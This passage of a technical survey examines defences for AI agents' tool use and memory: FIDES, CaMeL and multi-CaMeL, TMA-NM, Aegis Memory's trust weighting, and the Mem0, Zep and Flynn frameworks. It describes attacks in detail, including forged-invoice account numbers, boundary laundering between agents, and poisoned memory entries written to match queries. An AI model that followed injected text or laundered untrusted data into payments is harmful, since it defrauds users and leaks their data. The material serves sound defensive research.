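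### FIDES: labelling the conversation

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program before the tools return any results. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model choose one action at a time and read some of the results. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both systems as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern.

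Each FIDES label has two parts. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. Combined data keeps the restrictions of every part, so only people who could read both pieces may read the result:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If a tool result contains an untrusted part, FIDES puts that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can see an email's date, for example, but not its text. It can ask a quarantined model about the text or open the variable. Opening the variable changes the conversation's own label to untrusted, and the runtime then refuses consequential actions.

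A policy can set different trust requirements for different arguments of the same tool. Costa and colleagues give the example of a message whose recipient must be trusted, while its text may be untrusted. For a payment, a developer could require a trusted account number but allow an untrusted reference line.

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the model sometimes opened a hidden variable. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against either agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

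| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, the checks reduced the ordinary agent's score from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES recovered only 8 points of that loss. With the reasoning model o1, which handled the variables better, FIDES's advantage was 16 points. Many of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Paying a bill from an emailed invoice is the same kind of task.

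No attacks succeeded in the tests by Costa and colleagues, but they had labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Their labels were therefore certain to cover the attacks, whereas a real developer has to guess where attacks will come from. Costa and colleagues also note that their test policies did not check tool arguments, so the result doesn't cover the invoice attack, in which a false account number reaches the payment tool inside a variable.

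### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's request. If a company splits its accounts assistant into several agents, the agent that delegates a task takes the user's place. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether this creates a security weakness.

The researchers built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. They planted an injection in the database. The user asked the system to summarise all job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the coordinator followed their programs because their privileged models never received the planted text. But the coordinator copied the summary, including the injection, into its written instruction to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the injection as part of a user's request and added a step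 that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent a written instruction and a separate set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so outside data can be passed only in the variables, which keep their labels.

To measure the effect, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL on its own involved boundary laundering.

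On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. The two strongest models lost 13.4 and 0.85 points. Many tasks failed because a tool result revealed the need for a step that the program didn't include.

The experiments used no policies on tool arguments, so they show that multi-CaMeL stops an attacker from adding actions, but not that it stops an attacker from choosing the account number in a payment the user requested.

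Persistent memory creates a similar boundary between sessions. A saved note carries text from one session to a later one, much as an instruction carries text from one agent to another.

### What happens when a saved value loses its label

*MemLineage* points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. The approach doesn't require this. Its formal model also labels stored data, and a tool that reads the data passes the label on. But to keep labels between runs, a developer has to build a memory store that saves them.

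Without such a store, the false account number arrives on the first day as untrusted data, and FIDES would refuse a payment to it. The assistant then saves the number in a note. Three weeks later, the memory tool returns the number with no label, so the runtime applies a default one. If the default marks the agent's memory as trusted, the payment goes through. If it marks all memory as untrusted, the assistant can't pay any supplier from its notes.

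The note also loses its list of permitted readers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) warns that, without mandatory labels on memory, information leaks between sessions by default.

*SPA* keeps the labels, and its main example is an agent that stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. On Tuesday the planning model sees a description of the stored invoice but not its contents, and writes a complete plan. Code then checks the labels through the whole plan before any step runs. If the plan fails this check, SPA ends the request and doesn't let the model revise the plan, because repeated attempts might help an attacker.

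In a version of AgentDojo with linked requests, attacks on SPA succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. Turning on the label checks reduced utility from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. The checks mostly rejected plans that passed outside data to a consequential action, which many legitimate tasks require. For example, they would refuse a supplier's real account number from a genuine invoice just as they would refuse an attacker's. Hiding the contents of memory was not the main cause of the lost utility, because later requests still retrieved the stored item they needed in 89.9 percent of cases.

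### TMA-NM: tying permission to origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes a gate that gives outside information a way to gain permission. The system is called TMA-NM, for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". Non-malleable means that an attacker can't raise an entry's authority by rewording it or passing it through another tool. TMA-NM has four mechanisms:

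- Origin binding sets an entry's authority when the runtime saves it, according to the channel it came through. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may drive actions, and the agent's own notes may only inform answers. External content has no authority, though the agent may still mention it along with its source.
- Propagation keeps the external label on anything derived from external content. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything the agent passed to it was trusted.
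- Elevation lets an external value drive an action if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user authorises that specific action.
- A log records each decision in a chain of hashes, so that later changes to the record are detectable.

Before a consequential action, the runtime follows this procedure:

1. Read the security-relevant value v from the tool call, such as the account number in a payment.
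2. Find U, the set of retrieved external entries that led to v. If U is empty, allow the action.
3. Find C, the set of independent trusted sources that confirm v. If C has at least two members, allow the action.
4. If the user has just authorised this exact action, use up the authorisation and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

Sources count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and don't take their data from a common source. Louck's example of independent sources is a company's internal register and a confirmation from a bank. Two services from the same vendor would count as one source.

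The user's authorisation covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works only once. If the account number changes after the user approves the payment, the authorisation no longer applies.

### Three ways to launder the account number

Louck identifies three routes by which untrusted content can come to look trustworthy.

In self-summary, the agent rewrites the content as its own note, as the accounts assistant does in its weekly summary. Under TMA-NM, the summary keeps the external label.

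In a trusted-tool echo, a tool the runtime trusts returns the attacker's content. The assistant might send the account number to a formatting tool and get it back with spaces between the digits. The output stays external because the input was external.

In faked corroboration, the attacker plants the same claim several times, for example by listing the new account on three invoices. He and Yu's rule could count these as independent, but TMA-NM counts none of them, because it lets only trusted sources confirm a value. For the same reason, a line in an invoice saying that the bank has verified the account has no effect.

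When the second clerk asks the agent to pay the supplier, v is the attacker's account number and U contains the note based on the invoice. The register still lists the old account, and the bank has not confirmed the new one. The runtime therefore refuses the payment unless the clerk authorises that exact account and amount, which a careless clerk might do. The runtime handles a genuine change of bank the same way, and a phone call to the supplier on a known number would usually show whether a change is genuine.

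This procedure does less to guard against the remark about approval. Suppose a dishonest supplier leaves its account number unchanged, inflates the bill and adds only the remark. The assistant takes the account number from the register, so U is empty and the runtime allows the payment without asking the manager. A developer could also count the amount as security-relevant. A simpler fix would be for the runtime to require the manager's approval for every payment, whatever the agent's notes contain.

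### Results on eight models

Louck compared TMA-NM with four alternatives in invented scenarios from fields such as payroll and procurement. The tests used eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, from six companies. Each defence faced 192 trials of the direct attack and 192 of each of the three laundering routes. The table gives percentages, and the laundering column averages the three routes.

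| Defence | Direct attack succeeded | Laundered attack succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Labels within a single run | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With no successes in 192 trials, the 95 percent interval for TMA-NM's failure rate on each route reaches 2.0 percent.

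In another test, Louck removed one mechanism at a time. The attacks were obvious, disguised or written with knowledge of TMA-NM, and against an undefended agent they succeeded 44, 28 and 22 percent of the time, respectively. Removing origin binding returned attack success to exactly these rates. Without elevation, the attacks still failed, but utility fell from 96 to 77 percent because the runtime blocked legitimate actions based on outside information. Removing the log changed neither attack success nor utility, as expected, since the log is a tool for auditors.

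TMA-NM also worked with Mem0, which rewrites information as it stores it. The rewriting could not change the labels because the runtime kept them in its own record. Over 96 attack trials on six models, the attack success rate fell from 50 percent to zero. The defended and undefended agents completed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions. In a longer task, where the agent looked up information over several turns before acting, the attack success rate fell from 61.7 percent to zero.

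Louck also proved the central security property with a program that checks every reachable state of a formal model. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources, and none of its 3,270 reachable states violates the property. Another automated check shows that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, and a hand-written argument extends this to any number of entries and sessions. The proof covers the rules but assumes that the labels are correct.

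### Failures built into the comparison

The main comparison is weaker evidence than its zeros suggest. Against an undefended agent, the laundered attacks succeeded 74 percent of the time by self-summary, 68 percent by tool echo and 61 percent by faked corroboration. The lineage defence allows the first two routes and blocks the last, so its average is

(74 + 68 + 0) / 3 ≈ 47

The other rows follow the same pattern. On each route, a defence either blocks every attack or leaves the attack success rate unchanged, because a fixed rule in the code makes the decision. The experiment therefore measures how often an undefended model attempts the attacker's action, not how well CaMeL, FIDES or MemLineage would perform.

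The row for labels within a single run represents CaMeL and FIDES. Louck's setup for this baseline presumes that memory is clean and treats every retrieved entry as trusted, so the 84 percent failure rate was inevitable. This fairly represents an agent that drops its labels when it saves a value, but not SPA or a version of FIDES with labelled storage, either of which should refuse the direct attack.

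The lineage baseline is similarly handicapped, because it assumes that a summary loses its link to the invoice and that the runtime then trusts the summary. MemLineage can fail this way, but not in its coarse setting, which marks notes much as TMA-NM's propagation rule does. Louck accepts that a lineage system whose origin labels survived every transformation would be a form of TMA-NM, so the gap between 47 percent and zero comes mostly from the assumption that links are lost.

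A stricter lineage rule refuses any action whose source is unclear. In tests on three models, it reduced the success rate of self-summary attacks from 78 percent to zero, but it still allowed 74 percent of tool-echo attacks. It also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

The evidence against content scoring is better, because one test used real model judgements. A model rated each entry from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the runtime blocked an entry. A threshold that allowed every legitimate action also allowed 25.9 percent of the laundered attacks. The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. A laundered account number looks like any other account number, so this result plausibly holds well beyond the benchmark.

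### Finding the entries behind a value

To find U, the runtime must identify which entries led the model to a particular value. In the main comparison, it could read each entry's label directly from the scenario. In the tests with different attack styles, it searched for matching text, which Louck concedes an attacker could evade. The attacker could, for example, write the account number in words or split it between two invoices.

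A missed entry is dangerous because the procedure allows the action when U is empty. Louck suggests giving each value a tag that stays with it throughout the agent's work, as in CaMeL, but leaves this to future research. Even then, a model that assembles a number from fragments in its prompt might produce an untagged number.

For payments, a developer can avoid most of this difficulty by having the runtime refuse by default. It would allow a payment only if a trusted source supplied the account number, regardless of what the model had read. If the runtime couldn't trace the number, it would refuse the payment. This requires a list of correct values, which a company can keep for account numbers but not for the text of an email.

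### Wrong values from trusted channels

TMA-NM assumes that the runtime can authenticate every channel and label it correctly. A clerk who pastes the account number into the chat breaks this assumption, because the runtime then treats the number as the user's input and allows it to be used for a payment without further checks.

A supplier portal poses a similar problem. Many companies let suppliers update their own bank details online, and a developer might well list the portal as a trusted tool. An attacker with a supplier's password could change the account number. The assistant would send the portal only the supplier's name, which is trusted, so the false number it got back would also be labelled as trusted. The propagation rule checks what the agent sends to a tool, but not how the tool got its data. Xu and colleagues' rule also considers the data the tool read, so it would catch this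 if the portal recorded who entered each number.

The runtime looks for two confirming sources only when an external entry led to the value. If a number comes straight from the portal, U is empty and the payment goes through without confirmation. One compromised tool is therefore enough to get a payment through, although Louck presents the two-source requirement as a limit on the damage from one compromised channel.

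The requirement helps when a compromised source is used to confirm an external value. In tests on three models, attacks never succeeded with one compromised source, but they succeeded 67 percent of the time with two independent ones. When the two compromised sources belonged to the same domain, the success rate was 67 percent if the runtime counted them separately and zero if it checked their domains. Requiring three sources also stopped attacks that used two compromised sources.

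It is hard to check whether sources are independent in an ordinary office. If a clerk updates the supplier register from the forged invoice, the attacker's number will match the register. It will also match the accounting software if that software copies its data from the register. The two systems may have different vendors and administrators, and the runtime won't detect that one copies from the other unless someone has recorded it.

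### What the utility figure leaves out

TMA-NM's 100 percent utility covers legitimate actions that two independent sources had confirmed. When an external value lacked that confirmation, the runtime never allowed the action without asking the user. Louck counts this as correct behaviour, and most finance departments would probably agree in the case of a payment to a new account.

How often the agent must ask the user for approval depends on how often its actions lack two confirming sources, which nobody has measured. A small company may have only one source, its own register. In the test of different thresholds, a legitimate action with one confirming source always needed the user's approval under the default setting. An assistant that replies to new addresses or books services from emailed quotes could have to ask the user to approve most of its actions.

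Louck recommends two sources for routine, reversible actions and at least three for large payments or changes to passwords. The most sensitive actions should need fresh authorisation from the user. Existing suppliers rarely change their bank details, and a mistake is expensive, so a company could reasonably require fresh authorisation for every such change.

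## False statements with correct labels, and the cost of ranking by trust

An action gate suits payments because the runtime can check one account number before any money moves. But much of what an agent takes from memory goes into answers and summaries, and a gate can't check every sentence of those. There the runtime can use two softer defences: filtering entries before it stores them, and favouring entries from trusted channels when it retrieves them. Both are weaker against false statements that contain no instructions.

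### An ordinary sentence that is false

Without the remark about approval, the forged invoice contains only a supplier's name, the usual billing details and an account number. The assistant then records the false claim that the supplier uses this account. The note contains no instructions, its wording is unremarkable and its label, "external source", is correct.

A filter that reads only the text can't tell this note from an honest one, as the example of two companies with identical notes showed. Such a filter can catch some false statements that contradict themselves or something its model learned in training. It can also detect typing errors in many account numbers from their check digits. But the attacker's account is a real one with correct check digits, and the model is unlikely to have learned a small supplier's bank details.

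*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) reached a similar conclusion about fake news. It examined classifiers that try to detect lies from writing style. Language models write true and false content in the same style, and even a fairly weak model could reverse a statement's meaning without the best classifier detecting it. Human readers were fooled too, but they did better with access to outside information.

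*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on agents that learn from past experience. One type of attack replaced part of an authentic history with invented records that supported a bad decision. The study counted only questions that the agent answered correctly both without memory and with clean memory. When the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack succeeded 66.2 percent of the time. A keyword filter and a sanitiser left that figure unchanged, and a language model acting as judge reduced it to 65.3 percent. The best of the five defences lowered it only to 60.7 percent.

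Even a filter that caught every false statement would miss some attacks, because true records can mislead. In another of Pan and colleagues' tests, every record was authentic, but the attacker controlled which contexts the records came from, so the agent learned a rule that was too broad. The agent behaved properly on 99.4 percent of questions within the original context, but on only 26.7 percent outside it. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes a related attack on agents that read social media. A post truthfully describes a preference of its publisher's user, and the victim's agent saves it as the victim's own. A content review finds nothing false, and the provenance record correctly names the publisher.

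A statement can also become false after the agent saves it. *Manufactured Confidence* includes a test with no attacker, in which an employee lost administrator status in a session the agent never saw. The memory products Mem0 and LangMem both kept the earlier promotion as a plain fact, and an agent then granted every request that exceeded the employee's real access rights. These made up 69 percent of all requests with Mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the same session, both products updated the entry and the agent granted no such requests. These rates come from only 16 requests per condition.

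### Three false entries per question

The most direct measurement of this attack comes from the developer of Aegis Memory, a released memory system for agents. In August 2026 he tested his own company's product and reported, among other results, that one of its default defences had no measurable effect.

The tests used LongMemEval, a benchmark that places the evidence for each question among about 50 sessions of chat history. Aegis stored each exchange between user and assistant as an entry, about 250 per question. For each question, it retrieved the 15 highest-ranked entries and passed them to Claude Sonnet 5, which had to answer from them or say that they did not contain the answer. On a sample of 120 questions with clean memory, accuracy was 0.850.

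The developer then gave another model each question with its true answer, and had it write a plausible false answer and three short chat exchanges asserting that false answer. These exchanges reused the question's main words but contained no instructions. The model wrote them in one pass, without tuning them against the search or the filter. The 360 false entries made up 1.2 percent of the stored entries.

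Accuracy fell to 0.300. A false entry ranked first for every question, and false entries took up three of the 15 places in the retrieved text.

The attacker knew the exact question, which many real attackers would not. But someone who forges an invoice has a similar advantage, because a clerk will almost certainly ask the assistant to pay the supplier listed on it.

Aegis also filtered every entry before storing it, and the filter rejected none of the 360. The filter's four stages check an entry's size and structure, search for passwords and personal data, look for known injection patterns, and pass some entries to a language model. It is reasonably good at its intended job, catching 83.2 percent of a standard set of injections hidden in tool results and wrongly flagging 3.5 percent of harmless sentences that contained typical trigger words.

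Some of that success was accidental. Before the language model stage, the filter caught 62 percent of the hidden injections, but all of those detections came from its search for passwords and personal data, and none from its injection patterns. Neither stage has anything to detect in a false statement about where someone works or banks.

### How much similarity trust can outweigh

If false entries get into the store, the runtime can still try to rank them below trusted ones. Memory search usually converts the query and each entry into lists of numbers and measures how closely they match, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Aegis adds a bonus for trust:

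score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

The weights w_s and w_t set how much each part counts. Aegis also scores an entry's age, its past usefulness and some provenance details, but these terms don't affect the ranking if they are equal across entries. The trust value depends on the channel, and in the test it was 0.7 for the genuine conversations and 0 for the false entries, which were labelled "untrusted".

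A trusted entry therefore ranks above an untrusted one when

w_s × s_trusted + w_t × 0.7 > w_s × s_untrusted

where s is each entry's similarity to the query. Rearranging this gives the largest advantage in similarity that trust can outweigh:

s_untrusted − s_trusted < w_t × 0.7 / w_s

Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, which gives a limit of 0.175. The false entries scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence because they copied the question's wording. The developer then tried w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45, which raises the limit to 0.544.

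| Memory and weights | Similarity advantage that trust can outweigh | Accuracy | False entries' share of retrieved text | Questions with a false entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | not applicable | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, no trust weighting | 0 | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, shipped weights | 0.175 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, corrected weights | 0.544 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

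The shipped weights did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.80). The developer had chosen them by intuition, and checking them against the inequality would have revealed the problem in advance.

In the invoice example, suppose the attacker's note has a similarity of 0.82 to the clerk's request, and a trusted note with the supplier's real account has a similarity of 0.50. Under the shipped weights, the attacker's note scores 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.492 and ranks above the trusted note, which scores 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405. Under the corrected weights, the attacker's note scores 0.369 and the trusted note scores 0.470, so the trusted note ranks first.

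A false entry can do harm without ranking first, because the model reads all 15 retrieved entries. With the corrected weights, a false entry could rarely outrank the true evidence, but it could still outrank an unrelated trusted entry and take one of the lower places. That probably explains why false entries still made up 8.8 percent of the retrieved text, a little over one entry in 15, and why accuracy recovered only to 0.475.

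### When honest information is untrusted too

In these tests, the untrusted label marked all the false entries and none of the genuine ones. This makes any defence based on the label look good, so the developer built two more sets of memories in which some genuine entries were also labelled untrusted.

In the first, he relabelled a fifth of the irrelevant entries as untrusted, then added the same false entries. About 94 percent of the untrusted entries were now harmless. The corrected weights raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. The search found the true evidence for 99 percent of questions with and without the weighting, so without it the model usually answered wrongly despite having that evidence. The weighting helped by removing competing text, but some of the gain came from removing harmless but distracting entries, which a real system could not count on.

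In the second set, the true answer carried the untrusted label, and there were no false entries. Accuracy was 0.858 without trust weighting and 0.042 with the corrected weights. With those weights, the search did not return the evidence for any of the 120 questions. The developer had predicted this before running the test.

The corrected weights kept all the honest outside evidence from reaching the model, but still let through some of the attacker's entries. They deduct 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 from an untrusted entry relative to a trusted one, while even a perfect match earns only 0.45 for similarity. An honest entry can't make up that difference when there are about 250 entries on related subjects, because nobody wrote it to resemble the question. The attacker's entries were written to do so, which gave them a better chance of ranking high enough to reach the model.

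The failure was visible in 96.2 percent of cases because the model responded that it couldn't answer, which is much safer than a confident wrong answer. But an attacker could exploit this failure to disable a memory by routing genuine information through a channel with a low trust value. A careless integration could do the same by accident.

The second set is an extreme case, and the developer expects the loss to be proportional to the share of evidence that is untrusted. If a tenth of the answers came from outside sources, the agent would fail on about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer. An accounts assistant could fail on a much larger share, since most of what it knows about suppliers comes from their invoices and emails. When a supplier really changes banks, its notice starts with the same low trust value as the forgery, so the assistant may keep retrieving the old, closed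 account.

The developer tested only two settings of the trust weight but concludes that none would work well. Weights of 0.25 for trust and 0.50 for similarity, for example, would outweigh a similarity advantage of up to 0.35 for false entries, just above the measured 0.32. Nobody has tested whether honest outside entries would still rank high enough to be retrieved with these weights. That setting would also leave little margin against an attacker who revised the false entries to match the query more closely. The tests used one memory system and one method of measuring similarity, so the right weights could differ elsewhere.

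### Limiting the untrusted share of the prompt

The developer proposes replacing the trust bonus with a cap on the share of the retrieved text that untrusted entries may occupy. The attacker's text could not exceed the cap, however closely it matched the query, and honest outside information would still have some room in the retrieved text. He has not built or tested this.

The cap on untrusted entries would have to be low, because false entries took only three of 15 places in the original attack and a cap of 20 percent would have changed nothing. A cap of one entry would limit the attacker more. But if the true answer also came from outside, a false entry would probably take the only place, since the false entries matched the questions better than the true evidence did. Ranking the untrusted entries by something other than similarity might help, for example by giving each source a place.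 The cap also depends on correct labels, and the developer regards it as a complement to fixing each entry's origin when the runtime saves it, as TMA-NM does.

*MAP-Graph* (2026) is a design for memory shared between agents. Before ranking, it removes every entry that the requesting agent doesn't have permission to read, no matter how high the entry's similarity score. It then scales the remaining entries' scores by trust, rather than adding a bonus, to move doubtful evidence down the list without discarding it.

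Scaling involves the same trade-off. If the false entry has a similarity of 0.82 and the true entry 0.50, the true entry ranks first only if the false entry has less than 61 percent of its trust (0.50 / 0.82). If the runtime retrieves a fixed number of entries, moving an entry far enough down the list has the same effect as deleting it.

Another question is how to set the trust value. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that estimating it from an entry's wording is easy to exploit. A false statement in confident language earned a reliability of 0.96 out of 1. The proposed fix takes the lower of two values, one for the source and one for the wording:

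trust = min(source, wording)

An attacker can lower an entry's trust through poor wording but can't raise it above the channel's limit. When an attacker flooded the memory with repeated false entries, this rule kept the attack's success rate at zero, compared with 100 percent for simpler memories. The rule limits the weight of each entry but not how many untrusted entries reach the prompt.

### Warnings and second sources

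The runtime could show the model a doubtful entry with a warning instead of hiding it. *Manufactured Confidence* tested this on the false claim that an employee was an administrator. Without a warning, all five models wrongly granted 72 percent of the access requests. Labelling the entry as unverified reduced this to between 28 and 52 percent, depending on the model.

In the access tests, a direct instruction not to trust the entry stopped the wrong approvals, but the models then passed every request to a human even when the entry was correct. They did this because they had no other information to decide on.

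The models did much better with a second source. When three of them could check the memory against a staff directory, they refused every request that the false claim would have allowed and granted the legitimate ones, without asking a human. The directory was accurate by design, so the test does not show how the models would handle a second source that is wrong.

Checking whether sources agree is a poor substitute for checking a claim against a reliable reference. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested rules that admit a claim to shared memory if sources agree on it, if it is consistent with other claims, or if its source has authority. Under each rule, some false claims reached the final answer. Whether a claim was admitted depended more on the form of the second source than on whether the claim was true, even when the second source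 was a perfect copy of the first.

### What the defences cost when nobody is attacking

Most of an agent's work involves no attack, but a defence runs all the time. *The Price of Safety*, first published in September 2026 and revised in November, measured this everyday cost for simple versions of four defences:

- Sanitisation looks for typical injection wording before the runtime saves anything.
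- A provenance check gives less weight to entries from untrusted or unclear origins.
- Anomaly detection has a language model screen each turn of the conversation for signs of an attack.
- Reranking has a language model judge each retrieved entry and drop those it distrusts.

The agent answered 255 questions about five long conversations, three times under each condition. Only the defence changed between conditions. The table compares each condition with an undefended agent. The conversations contained no attacks, so the last column counts false alarms.

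| Defence | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | 0% | 0% of turns |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | 0% | 0% of turns |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranking | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved entries |
| All four together | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of retrieved entries |

No defence detectably reduced accuracy, although the experiment could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The apparent gain from anomaly detection is probably due to chance. The detector blocked one turn in each of three conversations, which changed what the memory system extracted from later turns. Rebuilding the memory could shift the result for a single conversation by as much as 9 points even when the defence blocked nothing.

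The first version of the study reported that reranking reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. But the agent with reranking ran on a different model from the undefended agent, and the change of model accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. When both agents ran on the same model, the loss disappeared.

Accuracy alone makes the reranker look better than it was. It withheld at least one entry on 14.9 percent of questions. In a hand check of 50 withheld entries, only 2 gave a reason for distrust, while 26 were relevant to the question. Withholding those 26 turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 3 cases, apparently because the agent could often manage without the missing entry. If a typed store holds each account number only once, the agent would have no other entry to use when that one is withheld.

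Other filters can raise false alarms much more often. The Aegis tests included two widely available injection detectors, ProtectAI's DeBERTa model and LLM Guard, and each flagged 42.8 percent of harmless sentences that contained trigger words. An agent using either one to filter its memory would have trouble storing information about computer security. The Aegis filter refused only 109 of 124,462 ordinary exchanges, all because they seemed to contain passwords.

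The provenance check had nothing to act on in the LoCoMo conversations, because that public dataset doesn't record where each turn came from. The zeros for the check therefore don't show that it has no drawbacks. In the Aegis test where the labels varied and the answers came from outside, trust weighting lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points with no attacks.

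## What agent memory frameworks record and enforce

Defences that rely on origin labels need software to record them. Few developers write a memory store from scratch, so the labels an agent can use depend largely on its framework. Mem0, an open-source memory layer with a hosted version, and Zep, a hosted memory service, both let an application label what it stores. Their documentation describes the products' features but not how well they stop attacks.

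### Typed labels around free text

Mem0's *Memory Poisoning in AI Agents* presents a simplified schema in which each entry has a type (such as fact, preference or task), a source (human, agent, tool or system), a user, a score, timestamps and tags. The content is natural language, so it could include the remark about approval.

By default, a model extracts the memories from the messages an application sends, and Mem0 treats metadata as optional. The sample program in the company's post shows how easily a source label can become useless. After each exchange, the program asks a model to condense anything worth keeping into one sentence. It then does the following:

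- It submits the sentence to Mem0 as a user's message, although a model wrote it.
- It gives every entry the same source label, "human_model_mixed", so the label can't separate one entry from another.
- It retrieves entries by user and keeps only their text, which discards the label.
- It pastes the text into a system message, where instructions have the most authority.

The post suggests filtering on the source "agent". No entry the program saves has that label, so the filter would either exclude nothing or return nothing. The program is only a short demonstration, and a developer could fix each problem. Mem0 also acknowledges that its structure doesn't automatically make an agent safe.

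Zep's *Memory security best practices* advises against putting retrieved memory in a system message. For OpenAI's models, it recommends passing the memory in a user message. For Anthropic's models, it recommends fetching memory through a tool call if the memory may contain outside material, because Anthropic documents tool results as the channel its models trust least. Voice agents often can't tolerate the delay of an extra call and have to use a weaker placement. Whether the memory arrives in a user message or a tool result, the model still reads it and may follow instructions in it.

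### Labels that follow a fact

Zep keeps the original of each input, which can be a message, part of a document or a structured record, and calls it an episode. It derives facts, entities (such as people and companies) and summaries from episodes. One fact may draw on several episodes, so Zep links each derived item to all the episodes it came from.

The application can attach metadata to an episode, such as its source and whether anyone has reviewed it. Under the rules in Zep's *Episode metadata projection*, a derived item receives the labels of every episode linked to it. If the accounting software and an invoice both contribute to a fact, its label becomes

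source: ["accounting_system", "invoice"]

This suits entries like the weekly summary.

Zep can restrict what an agent retrieves with a search filter or an access policy, which treat mixed sources differently. The filter accepts an item if at least one of its episodes matches. The access policy, available on enterprise plans, limits what an agent's key can read. For example, an agent whose key covers only the accounting system can't read a fact that draws on both that system and an invoice.

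If the accounts assistant searches only for approved material before a payment, the filter excludes the false account number as a separate fact, because it came from an unreviewed invoice. But Zep also keeps a summary of the supplier, which it links to every episode that mentions the supplier. One approved episode would be enough for the supplier's record to pass the filter, and the summary in it might contain the attacker's number. This is an inference from the matching rule, and a developer should test for it.

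An access policy could also block correct information. Zep links a fact to any episode that contradicts it, so the supplier's real account number would also carry the forged invoice's label. An agent allowed to read only facts from the accounting system might then lose access to the real number.

Zep's documentation is inconsistent about whether facts derived from chat messages keep the messages' metadata. The security guide says they don't, while the projection guide says they do. A developer who relies on metadata labels should save a labelled message and check whether the derived fact includes the label.

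### Trust computed from a source string

A memory guard from the open-source project Flynn, documented in pkg.go.dev's *guard* (2026), refuses an entry only if its source is untrusted and a scan of its content finds invisible characters, control characters that reorder displayed text, or obvious injection phrases. The guard computes trust from the prefix of the entry's source string.

| Source string for an entry | Computed trust | Refused if the scan finds something? |
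|---|---|---|
| user:clerk | Trusted | No |
| agent:weekly-summary | Semi-trusted | No |
| external:invoice | Untrusted | Yes |
| email:invoice (not a recognised prefix) | Semi-trusted | No |
| invoice (no prefix) | Semi-trusted | No |

The guard accepts trusted and semi-trusted entries even if they contain a suspicious phrase, because a legitimate note may quote an attack. It would save the false account number with an untrusted label, because the scan would find nothing suspicious in the number. The remark about approval would probably pass too if the attacker worded it as ordinary business news.

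The guard never fully trusts an entry with an unknown prefix, so the documentation calls this treatment fail-safe. However, a developer who mistakenly labels invoices with the unknown prefix "email:" gives them more trust than "external:" would and exempts them from refusal. Xu and colleagues' system treats unlabelled entries as untrusted, which is safer.

The guard also doesn't track lineage, so a weekly summary labelled "agent:" would raise the account number's trust level to semi-trusted. Flynn's developers have dropped the package from the latest version of their module, so it is more useful as an example than as a product to adopt.

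### Labels that block something

| Question | Mem0 | Zep | Flynn's guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content typed? | Free text with typed labels | Mostly text, linked in a graph | Text |
| What provenance does it record? | Optional metadata, such as a source | Links to every source episode, with the application's labels | One source string |
| Who sets the labels? | The application, or the model if it may fill in metadata | The application | The application |
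| Do labels survive merging and summarising? | A single source value can't name several sources | Derived items receive the labels of all their episodes | A new entry has only the label its writer supplies |
| What can the labels block? | Retrieval, if the application filters | Retrieval, through filters or access policies | Saving, if the content also fails a scan |
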